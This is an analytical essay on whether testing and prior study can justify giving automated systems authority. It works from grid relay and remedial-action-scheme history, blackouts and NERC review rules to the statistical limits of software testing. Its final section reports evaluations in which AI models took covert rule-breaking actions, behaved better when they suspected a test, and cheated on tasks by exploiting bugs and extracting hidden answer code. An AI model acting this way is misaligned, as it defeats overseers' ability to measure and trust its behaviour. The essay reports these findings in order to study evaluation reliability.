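Engineers could not have used relays only to advise operators at first and made them autonomous later, because a short circuit does its damage before an operator could act on the advice. Engineers could still study when a relay should trip.

Relay settings based on study could go out of date. The Federal Power Commission (1965), FERC's predecessor, traced the Northeast blackout of 9 November 1965 to backup relays at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. In 1956 a breaker on one of the plant's lines had failed to open during a fault, and the plant lost all its generation. Ontario Hydro, the owner, reviewed its backup protection and in January 1963 changed the relays on the five lines that took power north towards Toronto, so that each would trip its line at about 375 megawatts. The lines could carry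 considerably more, but the low setting let the relays detect faults further away.

In 1963 the lines carried much less power than the 375-megawatt relay setting. By November 1965 breakdowns at another Ontario power station had increased imports from the United States, and one of the five lines was carrying 356 megawatts on average. At 5.16 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the limit, and the relay disconnected the line. Its load shifted to the other four lines, and their relays disconnected them within about two and a half seconds. Ontario's grid operators had not known about the setting.

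The relays worked as intended. Their engineers had thought about the protection with some care after the 1956 failure, but nobody reconsidered it as power flows grew. Relays still trip when they should not, and utilities report these misoperations to NERC.

### Load shedding after the 1965 blackout

When the five lines opened, about 1,500 megawatts that had been serving the Toronto area surged through New York State instead. The lines there could not carry it, and within four seconds the region had split into pieces. The piece containing New York City and New England had too little generation, so its frequency began to fall. About 30 million people in the United States and Canada eventually lost power.

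Operators in southern New York and New England still had some time, as their systems collapsed between seven and twelve minutes after the first relay tripped. At Consolidated Edison, which served New York City, the system operator had full authority to disconnect customers or cut the ties to neighbouring utilities. But the company had no standing instructions on how far frequency should fall before the operator did so, and the industry's operating guide told operators to keep the grid connected if at all possible. The operator did not make a clear decision at once. The company's steam plants had about 1,100 megawatts of spare capacity but could not raise their output fast enough. In hindsight, the Federal Power Commission thought prompt load shedding in parts of New York could probably have prevented a city-wide blackout.

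The argument for automation here differed from the argument for relays. A person had the authority to act and a few minutes to do so, but still did not act in time. This showed that relying on a person could fail, which is weaker than showing that an automatic scheme would work.

The Federal Power Commission warned that disconnecting customers by hand might take too long, but it left experts to decide between automatic devices and operators with better instruments and more precise rules. Most of the utilities it surveyed within days of the blackout wanted to finish their studies before changing their designs. The commission published fuller studies in *Prevention of power failures* (1967), but some quick repairs went ahead in the meantime. According to Invention & Technology's *Learning from the Big Blackouts*, Ontario Hydro raised its relay settings within days, and American utilities added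 relays that would cut the connection if Ontario's power surged south again.

Utilities took longer to adopt automatic load shedding. When another blackout hit the mid-Atlantic states in June 1967, only one of the twelve utilities in the regional pool, Jersey Central, could automatically drop 30 per cent of its load. Two others were planning to install such relays. Utilities did not rush these devices into service, but they were persuaded by blackouts rather than by a run of successful trials. The 1965 blackout also led the industry to form NERC's predecessor in 1968, as First and Faugust (2025) recount in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, and the August 2003 blackout pushed Congress to make reliability standards mandatory.

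### Remedial action schemes as a substitute for equipment

The usual explanation for remedial action schemes is economic. A new line is expensive and can take years to build, whereas a scheme lets existing lines carry more power. This explanation is plausible, but there is little hard evidence about why utilities installed particular schemes.

One partial exception is the S Line scheme in southern California, on a line between San Diego Gas & Electric and a neighbouring utility, the Imperial Irrigation District. FERC and NERC (2012), in their inquiry into a blackout in the Southwest, found that the scheme was originally meant to protect the district's grid if two pieces of equipment failed together at a substation near San Diego. It was also meant to protect the district's only transformer of its kind at El Centro, which new generators nearby could have overloaded. The district later installed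 another transformer there, which removed that danger. Until then, the scheme had substituted for equipment the district had not yet bought. This fits the economic explanation, although the inquiry did not compare the costs.

A scheme that saves money can still be carefully planned. During the 1965 blackout, New York's St Lawrence hydroelectric plant automatically tripped five of its 16 generators when it lost its main lines to the south. The rest kept supplying nearby factories and towns. The plant's designers had planned for losing those lines. At Niagara, nobody had expected all five northern lines to fail together, and the Beck plant had no relays to trip its generators if they did.

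### The September 2011 blackout

The Southwest lacked that kind of planning in 2011. On the afternoon of 8 September, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona disconnected, as it had before without serious trouble, most recently in July. This time, 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico's Baja California lost power within eleven minutes.

The power that the line had carried moved onto neighbouring networks, including the Imperial Irrigation District's, where two transformers reached 130 per cent of their normal rating. The district had set their relays to trip at 127 per cent because such transformers are rare and expensive, and the relays automatically disconnected both in less than 40 seconds. Overheating develops more slowly than a short circuit, so it did not require a relay's speed. FERC had written in 2010 that correcting it by hand was "best left to system operators".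 FERC and NERC concluded that a higher setting might have given the operators time to prevent the cascade.

As the cascade spread, the S Line scheme tripped more than 400 megawatts of generation and then the line itself. By then its purpose was to protect another transformer at El Centro, which was carrying only 38 per cent of its normal rating and would not have tripped until it reached 178 per cent. San Diego had been depending on those generators, so the city drew more power from the north, through lines near the San Onofre nuclear plant. A separate automatic scheme there opened all five lines once the current stayed above a set value. Both reactors shut down, and San Diego and Baja California lost power. In the inquiry's simulations, the San Onofre scheme would not have operated if the S Line scheme had tripped only the line and left the generators running. Only the Imperial Irrigation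 District would then have lost power.

The owners had not studied how these devices would affect one another. The district supplied the S Line settings without checking them against its own relays. Southern California Edison, which owned the San Onofre scheme, had done no coordination study. It had classed the scheme as a "safety net", meant for rare events outside normal planning, and believed that safety nets did not require one. Until October 2011, the regional reliability body, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, did not count safety nets as remedial action schemes.

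The inquiry also simulated the San Onofre scheme operating by mistake on a normal day. It found that this could cause a blackout whenever San Diego's demand was above 3,500 megawatts, as it had been for 851 hours in 2010, or about a tenth of the year. FERC and NERC advised the owner and the state's grid operator to check the risk promptly and consider switching the scheme off in the meantime.

One scheme could black out a major city, and nobody had studied that risk. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a device's authority went no further than the studies behind it. The inquiry treated the missing studies as a fault, which supports the view that engineers believed they ought to do them. But the claim is about what engineers did, and the inquiry's own simulations show that the owners could have examined the same questions beforehand. Utilities have since connected solar and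 battery plants without fully studying how the firmware in the plants' inverters, the electronics that feed power into the grid, would respond to faults.

### The Pacific DC Intertie controller

The device that comes closest to earning trust in stages is a controller for the Pacific DC Intertie, and it may never have entered routine service. The Intertie is a direct-current line between the Pacific Northwest and southern California that can carry about 3,200 megawatts. Generators in the north of the western grid sometimes swing against those in the south, over a few seconds at a time. If the swings grow, they can trip lines across the region, and they contributed to the western grid's break-up in 1996. The controller can damp the swings by slightly raising or lowering the power on the line at the right moments.

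Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission, tested this idea in 1975. It calmed the slow swings between north and south but made some faster ones worse, and they did not put it into service. *PDCI Damping Controller Summary of Project Achievements* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) explains that the problem came from the signal guiding the controller, which was based on power flows on nearby alternating-current lines. In 2007, after several episodes of weak damping, Bonneville returned to the idea, starting with why the first attempt had failed. From 2013 it worked with Sandia National Laboratories and Montana Tech on a controller that compares precisely timed measurements from distant points on the grid.

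The team tested it in stages:

1. They ran thousands of simulations. Some of these, in a report by Pierre, Elliott and colleagues, looked specifically for unsafe behaviour before the team tried the hardware.
2. They ran the controller in open loop. Engineers disturbed the grid slightly and checked how the controller responded, without letting that response act on the grid.
3. They closed the loop from September 2016, so that the controller's commands changed the flow on the line, by at most 125 megawatts in either direction. In one test, engineers briefly switched on a 1,400-megawatt load in central Washington to set off a swing. Slides from NASPI (2018), an industry forum on grid measurement, put the improvement in damping at 4 to 5 per cent.

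The controller had to "do no harm" throughout. A supervisory program watched for repeated or missing data, implausible frequencies, excessive delays and loss of the satellite clock (Pierre, Wilches-Bernal et al., 2017, *Open-Loop Testing Results for the Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller*).

In June 2019 Schoenwald and colleagues were still describing the benefits the controller could deliver "once operational". Nothing published since seems to show that it entered routine service. The controller had the most careful testing of the four cases, but 44 years after the first trial it apparently had no standing authority to act.

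The controller probably stalled partly because the grid could manage without it. Operators already prevent dangerous swings by running the long lines well below their capacity, which works but wastes money. The expected gains from the controller were largely economic, such as carrying more power and postponing new lines. Research prototypes also stall for ordinary reasons, such as funding running out, so this case shows that good test results were not enough by themselves, but not that careful testing fails to lead to authority.

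### How much each reason counted

The weights below are judgements from these cases, and the cost entry for remedial action schemes is the least certain.

| Case | Study | Speed | Cost | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Chose the settings, which could go out of date | Decisive for short circuits, weak for overheating | Some; cautious settings protect expensive equipment | Prompted changes to settings |
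| Underfrequency load shedding | Moderate, much of it after 1965 | Strong; operators had minutes but acted too late | Little | Decisive |
| Remedial action schemes | Uneven: good at St Lawrence, absent at San Onofre | Depends on the problem | Probably strong, but thinly documented | Some |
| Pacific DC Intertie controller | Very strong, yet not sufficient | Strong; the swings last only seconds | Strong | Some, from the 1996 break-up |

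People who favour giving AI more autonomy can cite these cases as a precedent for skipping study, but the San Diego blackout makes it a poor one. The case for caution is stronger, because designers at St Lawrence had planned for the failure that occurred and nobody at San Onofre had. This contrast supports studying an automatic action before allowing it, but doesn't guarantee that organisations will do so. An AI agent that responds faster than an operator, or saves a utility the price of a new line, would appeal to its owner for the same reasons many of these devices did, whether or not anyone had finished studying it.

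## How offline studies justify an automatic grid action

Since January 2021, American utilities have had to follow *Remedial Action Schemes* (NERC standard PRC-012-2), so they can no longer decide for themselves whether a remedial action scheme needs studying. The standard took effect nearly 16 years after NERC's board adopted a first version. It allows a new scheme to act based on offline studies, which simulate in advance how the grid behaves with and without the scheme. Someone other than the scheme's owner must accept the studies.

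Most automatic equipment falls outside this procedure. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council's *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) reproduces the official definition of a remedial action scheme, which excludes 14 kinds of equipment, including ordinary protective relays, underfrequency load shedding by separate relays, automatic generation control, and damping controllers like the one for the Pacific DC Intertie. Separate rules cover some of these.

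### The owner's file

Before switching on a new scheme, the owner must send the reliability coordinator a file that contains, among other things:

- the outages and grid conditions the scheme is meant to deal with, and the action it will take;
- a summary of the technical studies, with their dates, the grid conditions they assumed and the outages they simulated;
- a description of what the grid would do if one faulty part set the scheme off by mistake, or if one failed part stopped it from acting;
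- an evaluation showing that the scheme will not interfere with other schemes and relays, which nobody had done for the two schemes that spread the 2011 San Diego blackout;
- details of the sensors, power supply, communications and logic, and of how the owner will test them;
- any plans for the grid that would affect the scheme later.

The coordinator may not see the full studies. NERC's drafters wanted the summary to be detailed enough to convince a reviewer that the scheme is necessary and its results acceptable.

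### Review and approval

The coordinator has four full calendar months to review the file and reply in writing, unless it and the owner agree on another schedule. A checklist covers the scheme's timing, its arming conditions, its interactions with other equipment and the effects of incorrect operation, and the coordinator can ask for more. If the review finds a reliability problem, the owner must resolve it before the scheme goes into service. The coordinator has the final say, and the owner has no deadline because it already wants the scheme running.

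NERC's drafters gave the reliability coordinator the job of reviewing these schemes because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than the other parties to have a business interest in the scheme. The Bonneville Power Administration complained that the four months allowed for review was far too long, because reviews in the West took two weeks. FERC kept the four months in Order No. 837, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), to have one timetable across the continent, and pointed out that the parties could agree on a shorter one.

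### Duties once the scheme is in service

| Duty | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the scheme against the grid as it now is | Planning coordinator, which studies the future grid over a wide area | At least once every five full calendar years |
| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate when expected | Owner | Within 120 full calendar days, or on an agreed schedule |
| Submit a plan to correct any deficiency | Owner | Within six full calendar months of learning of it or reporting it |
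| Test that the whole scheme works | Owner | At least once every six full calendar years, or twelve for a "limited impact" scheme |
| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least once every twelve full calendar months |

The five-year evaluation exists because the grid around the scheme changes. For example, a scheme might disconnect a particular group of customers to relieve a line. If those customers' demand grows, the scheme will disconnect more load than the planners simulated, and a false operation could cause damage that it would not have caused when the coordinator approved the scheme.

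Owners have to analyse successful operations as well as failures. They must establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether the grid reacted in an unintended way. A scheme could meet the first three criteria and still cause an unintended reaction.

In a functional test, engineers feed the scheme known grid states and check that it takes the right action in the expected time. They can test it in segments, and if the scheme operates correctly during a real event, that counts as a test of the segments that took part. Some regions had been testing more often than every six years. The drafters describe the six-year interval as a balance between the cost of testing and the risk from hidden faults.

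Approval does not expire, so in practice a scheme keeps its authority until somebody finds a reason to change or remove it. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, proposed requiring renewal every five years. FERC saw no reliability reason for this, since the five-year evaluation already ends with a finding that the scheme is effective, needs changes or should be retired.

The procedure has little track record. According to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation from the Texas reliability body, the first five-year evaluations of schemes that already existed in 2021 were due by 1 January 2026, and the first six-year tests are due by 1 January 2027.

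### Failing to act and acting by mistake

Engineers call a device dependable if it operates whenever it should, and secure if it operates only when it should. A scheme can fail either way, and fixing one kind of failure can make the other more likely.

A hypothetical controller has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real emergency and, over some period, a 1 in 100 chance of a false trip. If the owner installs two and lets either one act, the chance of missing the emergency falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a false trip rises to about 1 in 50. With three controllers and a rule that two must agree, each chance is about 1 in 3,400. These figures assume that the controllers fail independently, and voting would not correct a wrong setting that all three share.

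The standard covers both failures, but only when a single component causes them. If a component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still perform as well as the planning rules require for that outage. If a component malfunctions and triggers the scheme, the grid must stay stable, with no cascading blackout, no equipment above its rating and voltages within limits.

An owner can satisfy the rule on false trips by designing the scheme so that no single malfunction can cause one, for example through voting, even if a false trip from some other cause would black out a region. The coordinator's checklist covers whether somebody has identified the effects of incorrect operation in general, but it sets no limit on how bad they can be. So the studies for some powerful schemes depend on the claim that a false trip is very unlikely, which is weaker assurance than showing that it would be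 harmless.

Some schemes are designed for extreme events, which are combinations of failures so unlikely that the planning rules do not require the grid to withstand them. The owner therefore does not have to guard such a scheme against failing to act. But if one faulty part causes a false trip, the grid must still remain stable. This seems sensible, because a false trip could happen on any day, while the extreme event may never happen.

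### "Limited impact" schemes and Order No. 837

A scheme has "limited impact" if neither a false operation nor a failure to operate could cause or contribute to cascading, instability, voltage collapse or the uncontrolled break-up of the high-voltage grid. The owner proposes and justifies the label, and the reliability coordinator decides whether it applies. One example is a scheme that trips a generator to relieve one overloaded line, if studies show the overload would do no harm outside a contained area.

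These schemes are exempt from the single-component requirements because duplicate equipment would add complexity for little benefit. The planning coordinator still has to check every five years that the "limited" label fits. Some older schemes received the label automatically under existing regional categories. In the West, the relevant category covered only schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 megawatts of customer demand and less than 1,000 megawatts of generation, among other conditions. The failure of a "limited" scheme can therefore still remove about as much generation as a large power station produces.

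The limited-impact label eases only the requirements on a scheme's own hardware and testing. A grid that depends on such a scheme has to meet the same performance targets as any other. Those targets come from a separate standard, TPL-001-4 (since replaced by a newer version), which sets out the outages a planned grid must withstand and how well it must withstand them. For some outages, planners may cut off no more than 75 megawatts of customer demand beyond what the outage itself disconnects. FERC confirmed in Order No. 837 that PRC-012-2 changes none of these obligations.

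Bonneville and ITC, a transmission company, also wanted NERC's glossary to define "limited impact". Under Bonneville's version, the label would have depended on whether a scheme's effects stayed within a local area defined by the owner. FERC declined, reasoning that schemes were too varied for a common definition and that only one standard used the term, but it left room to reconsider. The footnote in PRC-012-2 therefore still serves as the definition, and it leaves much of the decision about what counts as contributing to a cascade to the coordinator's judgement.

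### A worked example

Suppose an area exports F megawatts to the rest of the grid over three lines, its only connections. Each line can carry 1,500 megawatts in an emergency. If one line fails, the other two can carry 3,000 megawatts between them, so F must never exceed 3,000. If two lines fail together, because a storm brings down the towers that hold both, the remaining line has to carry all F megawatts.

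The scheme watches the breakers on all three lines. When two lines open, it trips enough generation to bring the last one down to its rating:

generation to trip = F − 1,500, or nothing if F is 1,500 or less

| Exports before the outage (MW) | Flow on the last line with no scheme (MW) | Generation tripped (MW) | Flow with the scheme (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2,400 | 2,400 | 900 | 1,500 |
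| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Without the scheme, operators would have to limit exports to 1,500 megawatts all year to be ready for a double outage. The scheme doubles that limit for the price of some circuit breakers, sensors and communications equipment, so its owner has a strong reason to want it approved.

Planners have to simulate several cases at each level of exports. The ones below use 3,000 megawatts.

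1. *The scheme does nothing.* The last line carries twice its emergency rating, overheats and disconnects. The area then has 3,000 megawatts too much generation, and the rest of the grid is short by the same amount.
2. *The scheme works.* The flow falls to 1,500 megawatts, but planners must also check that voltages hold and that the remaining generators stay in step. Speed matters here. WECC's guide allows up to several minutes for an overheating line, but less than a second, and sometimes only a few cycles, for the fastest kinds of instability.
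3. *The scheme partly works.* Generators come in whole units. If the scheme signals three 500-megawatt units and one stays connected, the last line carries 2,000 megawatts, a third more than its rating. The planners might add a fourth unit as insurance, so that the scheme normally trips 2,000 megawatts.
4. *The scheme trips by mistake.* All three lines are healthy and now carry less than before, so nothing overloads there. The customers who were receiving the power must suddenly get it from elsewhere, which could overload other lines or lower the voltage. If exports had been 1,200 megawatts, the same false signal would have tripped nothing, since arming limits the harm from a false trip as well as the occasions for a real one.
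5. *Frequency falls.* The wider grid loses the tripped generation whether the scheme was right or wrong to act.

The size of that fall depends on how strongly the other generators respond. If they add 1,000 megawatts for every tenth of a hertz that frequency falls, losing 2,000 megawatts lowers it by about 0.2 hertz, to 59.8, after a brief deeper dip. In a smaller grid that adds only 250 megawatts per tenth, the same loss would push frequency towards 59.2. If load shedding starts at 59.5 there, the scheme would save a line but black out customers unconnected to it.

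WECC tells designers to avoid this. In the western grid, a scheme should never trip more generation than the loss the grid is planned to withstand, unless it also disconnects a matching amount of customer demand. If the limit were 1,800 megawatts, tripping the fourth unit in the example would exceed it by 200. The planners would then have to disconnect 200 megawatts of demand as well, lower the ceiling on exports, or find another way to cover for a unit that fails to trip. WECC also warns that the frequency problem appears five to ten seconds after the event, later than engineers normally check in stability studies.

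### The same calculation in Wyoming

*PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes a scheme of this kind at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming. The plant has four 530-megawatt coal units and sends most of its power west over three lines. The scheme lets operators send more power over those lines. The limit on the westward path is 2,400 megawatts, and if the scheme becomes completely unavailable, the plant has to cut its output to 1,300 megawatts.

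Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, give the formula it uses:

generation to trip = K × (F − A) − X

F is the flow west, and A is the arming level, which replaces the fixed 1,500 in the example. K usually equals one, and X is the amount the scheme has tripped in the last five seconds. The scheme recalculates up to 64 arming levels every 200 milliseconds, because the safe flow depends on the season, which equipment is already out and which fault occurs. The coefficients come from lookup tables that engineers filled in from their studies.

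The main concern at Jim Bridger is stability, not overheating. The studies found that, for some critical outages, coal units had to trip within five cycles of the fault, about a twelfth of a second, to keep the system stable. Based on the studies, the engineers also limited the scheme to tripping at most two of the four coal units in one pass.

PacifiCorp and its supplier revised the scheme's logic to account for new wind farms in eastern Wyoming, whose power would share the westward path. They ran 130 test cases on a simulator connected to real controllers. Planners had specified the right action for each case beforehand, which allowed the tests to expose some scenarios in which the scheme's action needed changing. The engineers who reported these results work for the scheme's owner and supplier, so they are not neutral, but their account is more believable because they admit to errors that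 the tests caught.

### Why planners cannot study everything

A grid with 5,000 lines, transformers and generators has 5,000 possible single outages. The number of pairs is

5,000 × 4,999 ÷ 2 = 12,497,500

At one second per simulation, testing the loss of each element alone would take less than an hour and a half, and testing every pair of losses would take nearly five months. There are also about 21 billion ways to lose three elements. These figures are for one state of the grid, and a winter night and a summer afternoon need separate runs, as does each level of exports.

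Planners therefore simulate only single outages and the multiple outages they consider credible, such as two lines on the same towers. They rely on experience and judgement to decide which are credible, and they can be wrong. In 1965, five lines tripped together at Niagara, which nobody had expected.

The studies for a scheme are more manageable than these figures suggest, because they mainly have to cover the situations in which it would act. The scheme in the example responds only to the loss of two particular lines. If another pair of elements fails on the far side of the grid, the scheme stays idle, so planners don't need to predict its behaviour in that case. They can concentrate on the conditions in which the two lines might fail, and on false trips.

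Offline studies work best for what WECC calls event-based schemes, which directly detect a particular outage. A parameter-based scheme acts when a measurement, such as the current on a line, changes significantly, whatever the cause. The San Onofre scheme acted on high current, and a chain of trips that its owner had not studied triggered it.

### What the studies take for granted

Offline studies justify an automatic action only if, in real operation, the grid resembles the simulated one, the scheme's inputs mean what the engineers thought they meant, and the scheme responds as it did in the studies.

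*An accurate grid model.* At Jim Bridger, tripping a distant wind farm relieves the lines less than tripping a nearby coal unit. Shah and colleagues simulated the loss of 497 megawatts of coal and of 627 megawatts of wind, found similar voltages, and concluded that the scheme should trip 1.3 megawatts of wind for every megawatt of coal it would otherwise trip. Simulation gives this ratio without causing a real outage, but the ratio is only as accurate as the model of the lines, generators and loads between the wind farm and the coal plant. New lines or power stations could change it. The standard's five-year interval between evaluations is adequate only if such changes are slow, or if somebody notices a big one and evaluates the scheme early, as the rules allow.

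Designers can guard against misleading signals in the example scheme because it has few inputs, and each can go wrong in a limited number of ways. The scheme detects an open line through a contact that moves with the breaker. WECC lists many ways this signal can be misleading. A technician may isolate a breaker for maintenance and then close it for a test, so that the contact indicates a line in service when no power can flow. Somebody may leave a maintenance switch in the wrong position. A line can also be open at its far end while the local breaker stays closed. Designers can check the contact against the current on the line, monitor both ends, and arrange the logic so that losing a communication channel does not cause a false trip.

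The studies describe what a scheme will do years later because its logic stays the same until somebody changes it. Some schemes add action step by step as the grid reacts, but they still follow rules that engineers wrote and can simulate. Testing every six years would make little sense for a controller that revised its own rules every week. PRC-012-2 requires the reliability coordinator's approval for any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting an error.

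## Whether testing can justify autonomy for a general-purpose model

Planners can study a remedial action scheme in advance because they know what it measures and how it will respond to each measurement. Nobody knows this about a general-purpose model, so letting one act alone requires another kind of evidence, most obviously from testing. A utility could put the model through many realistic situations, count its mistakes, and let it act alone if there are few enough. How much authority such a test can justify depends mainly on how rare the mistakes have to be and how closely the test resembles the job.

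### The number of possible inputs

The example scheme in the last section reads the state of three lines, each open or closed, and the area's exports, which run from 0 to 3,000 megawatts. If planners simulated exports in one-megawatt steps, they would have 8 × 3,001 = 24,008 cases to run. At one second per case, a computer would finish in under seven hours.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a prompt is 1,000 tokens long, or a page or two of text. Any token can fill each position, so the number of possible prompts is

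100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that no control room would produce. But even if only one in 10^4,000 made sense, 10^1,000 would remain, and real prompts are often much longer.

A system can have a huge number of possible inputs and still be testable. The current on a line can take endlessly many values, yet a technician tests a relay at only a few of them, because a relay that trips at 800 amps and at 1,000 will also trip at 900. The same inference fails for software. Software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a program's output can jump when its input changes slightly. Programs therefore fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than under too much load as a beam does.

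They were writing about conventional programs, but the difficulty applies to language models as well. Adding the word "not" to a maintenance note can reverse the correct switching decision, and a tester cannot tell from the model's results on similar notes whether it will take the word into account. Engineers also cannot build in a safety margin. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will almost certainly carry ordinary traffic, but a model that solves a hard switching problem may still get an easy one wrong.

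### What a run of clean tests proves

Statistical testing makes it unnecessary to cover every input. The tester draws trials at random from the situations the model will meet in service and counts the failures. If the model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

When this chance is below 5 per cent, a tester who sees a clean run can reject p as too high, with 95 per cent confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the boundary lies at

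p ≈ 3/n

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000. The times below assume that each simulated trial takes ten minutes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time on one simulator | Time on 100 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 57 years | 7 months |
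| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5,700 years | 57 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials required from 30,000 to about 47,000. If the developer repairs the fault instead, then strictly speaking there is a new system to test. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only another long run without failures would give confidence that the repair had not done so.

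Whether an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the model acts and what a mistake does. An agent that made 100 switching decisions a day would get one wrong every 100 days on average. At 1 in a million, it would make a mistake about every 27 years, but if 100 control rooms used it, one of them would see a mistake about every 100 days. That rate might be tolerable if the worst result were an hour's wasted work, but it would be unacceptable if one wrong decision could black out a city.

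The trials also have to represent the job. If emergencies make up one situation in a thousand, a realistic set of 30,000 trials contains about 30 of them. Handling all 30 correctly would rule out only emergency failure rates above roughly one in ten. A model that mishandled one emergency in twenty would have about a one in five chance of getting through all 30 without a mistake. Testers can run thousands of emergencies separately if they know what the emergencies will look like. Grid planners face the same problem of anticipating emergencies when they choose which double outages to simulate.

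### The 1993 argument against testing for very low failure rates

Two papers published in 1993 showed how quickly statistical testing becomes impractical as the required reliability rises. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average about ten billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

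Littlewood and Strigini explain why civil aviation has a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Both papers consider ways around the long test, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which testers removed six bugs from a program, one at a time, and the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

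Another way is to have separate teams write versions of a program and take a vote among the outputs. Experiments found that this helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

A developer can also rely on its record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past product as a trial of the development method. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is

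(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten products have succeeded, the formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, which leaves a one in twelve chance that it falls short. An AI developer that cites the safety of its earlier models is making this argument, and the formula makes the argument look stronger than it is by assuming that the new model resembles the old ones.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one, and only a one in ten chance of another 9,000. Combining test results with a good record justifies more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain falls far short of the strictest requirements.

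### Replies to the argument

The 1993 papers concern extremely low failure rates, which many jobs do not require. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he adds, simply following a safety standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

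Butler and Finelli themselves make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that a computer can test quickly. Their flight controller reads its inputs ten times a second. A system that takes one input a day has far fewer chances to fail, so the expected test falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years if each trial takes a tenth of a second. That is encouraging for an agent that makes one important decision a day, although a language model may need minutes for each task. At ten minutes a trial, the test would take about 7,900 years, which 10,000 copies running in parallel could complete in under ten months.

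Somebody would then have to mark more than 400 million answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment, especially whatever decides that each answer is right. A formula gives the correct answer for an overcurrent relay, but experienced engineers might disagree about the correct switching in an unusual emergency.

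Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They said the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and that better methods can move it. But they still held that some requirements exceed what a developer can demonstrate before a system enters service. In those cases, society can refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement at first. They want people to make that choice as a political decision about risk, without overstating the technical evidence to justify it.

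A weaker requirement can make sense where people already fail often. The 1993 paper gives the example of surgical robots, which might reduce the overall risk even if they were only moderately reliable. The same could be true of a control-room agent, since human operators under pressure can also act too late. But to compare the two, a utility would need to know how often its operators fail in emergencies, which are rare for them too.

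Grid devices never had to pass a statistical test of this kind. One functional test every six years provides almost no evidence about a device's failure rate. Engineers trust a remedial action scheme because they can read its logic, which is short enough that it might contain no mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini think good engineering practice is better evidence that a system has no mistakes than that it has any particular failure rate. Nobody would claim that a model with billions of parameters has no mistakes, so the case for trusting it has to rely much more on testing than the case for trusting a relay does.

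### Tests of AI models in 2025 and 2026

Statistical testing works only if a system behaves the same in service as in the test and the tester scores it correctly. Recent results give reason to doubt both conditions.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the models took fewer covert actions when it did. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement would disappear outside the tests. For such a model, 30,000 trials without a failure would put an upper limit on its failure rate only in situations that look like tests.

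Tests can also be hard to score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating, and Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

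| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so a reader who wants to know what Sol can do has to rely on METR's judgement.

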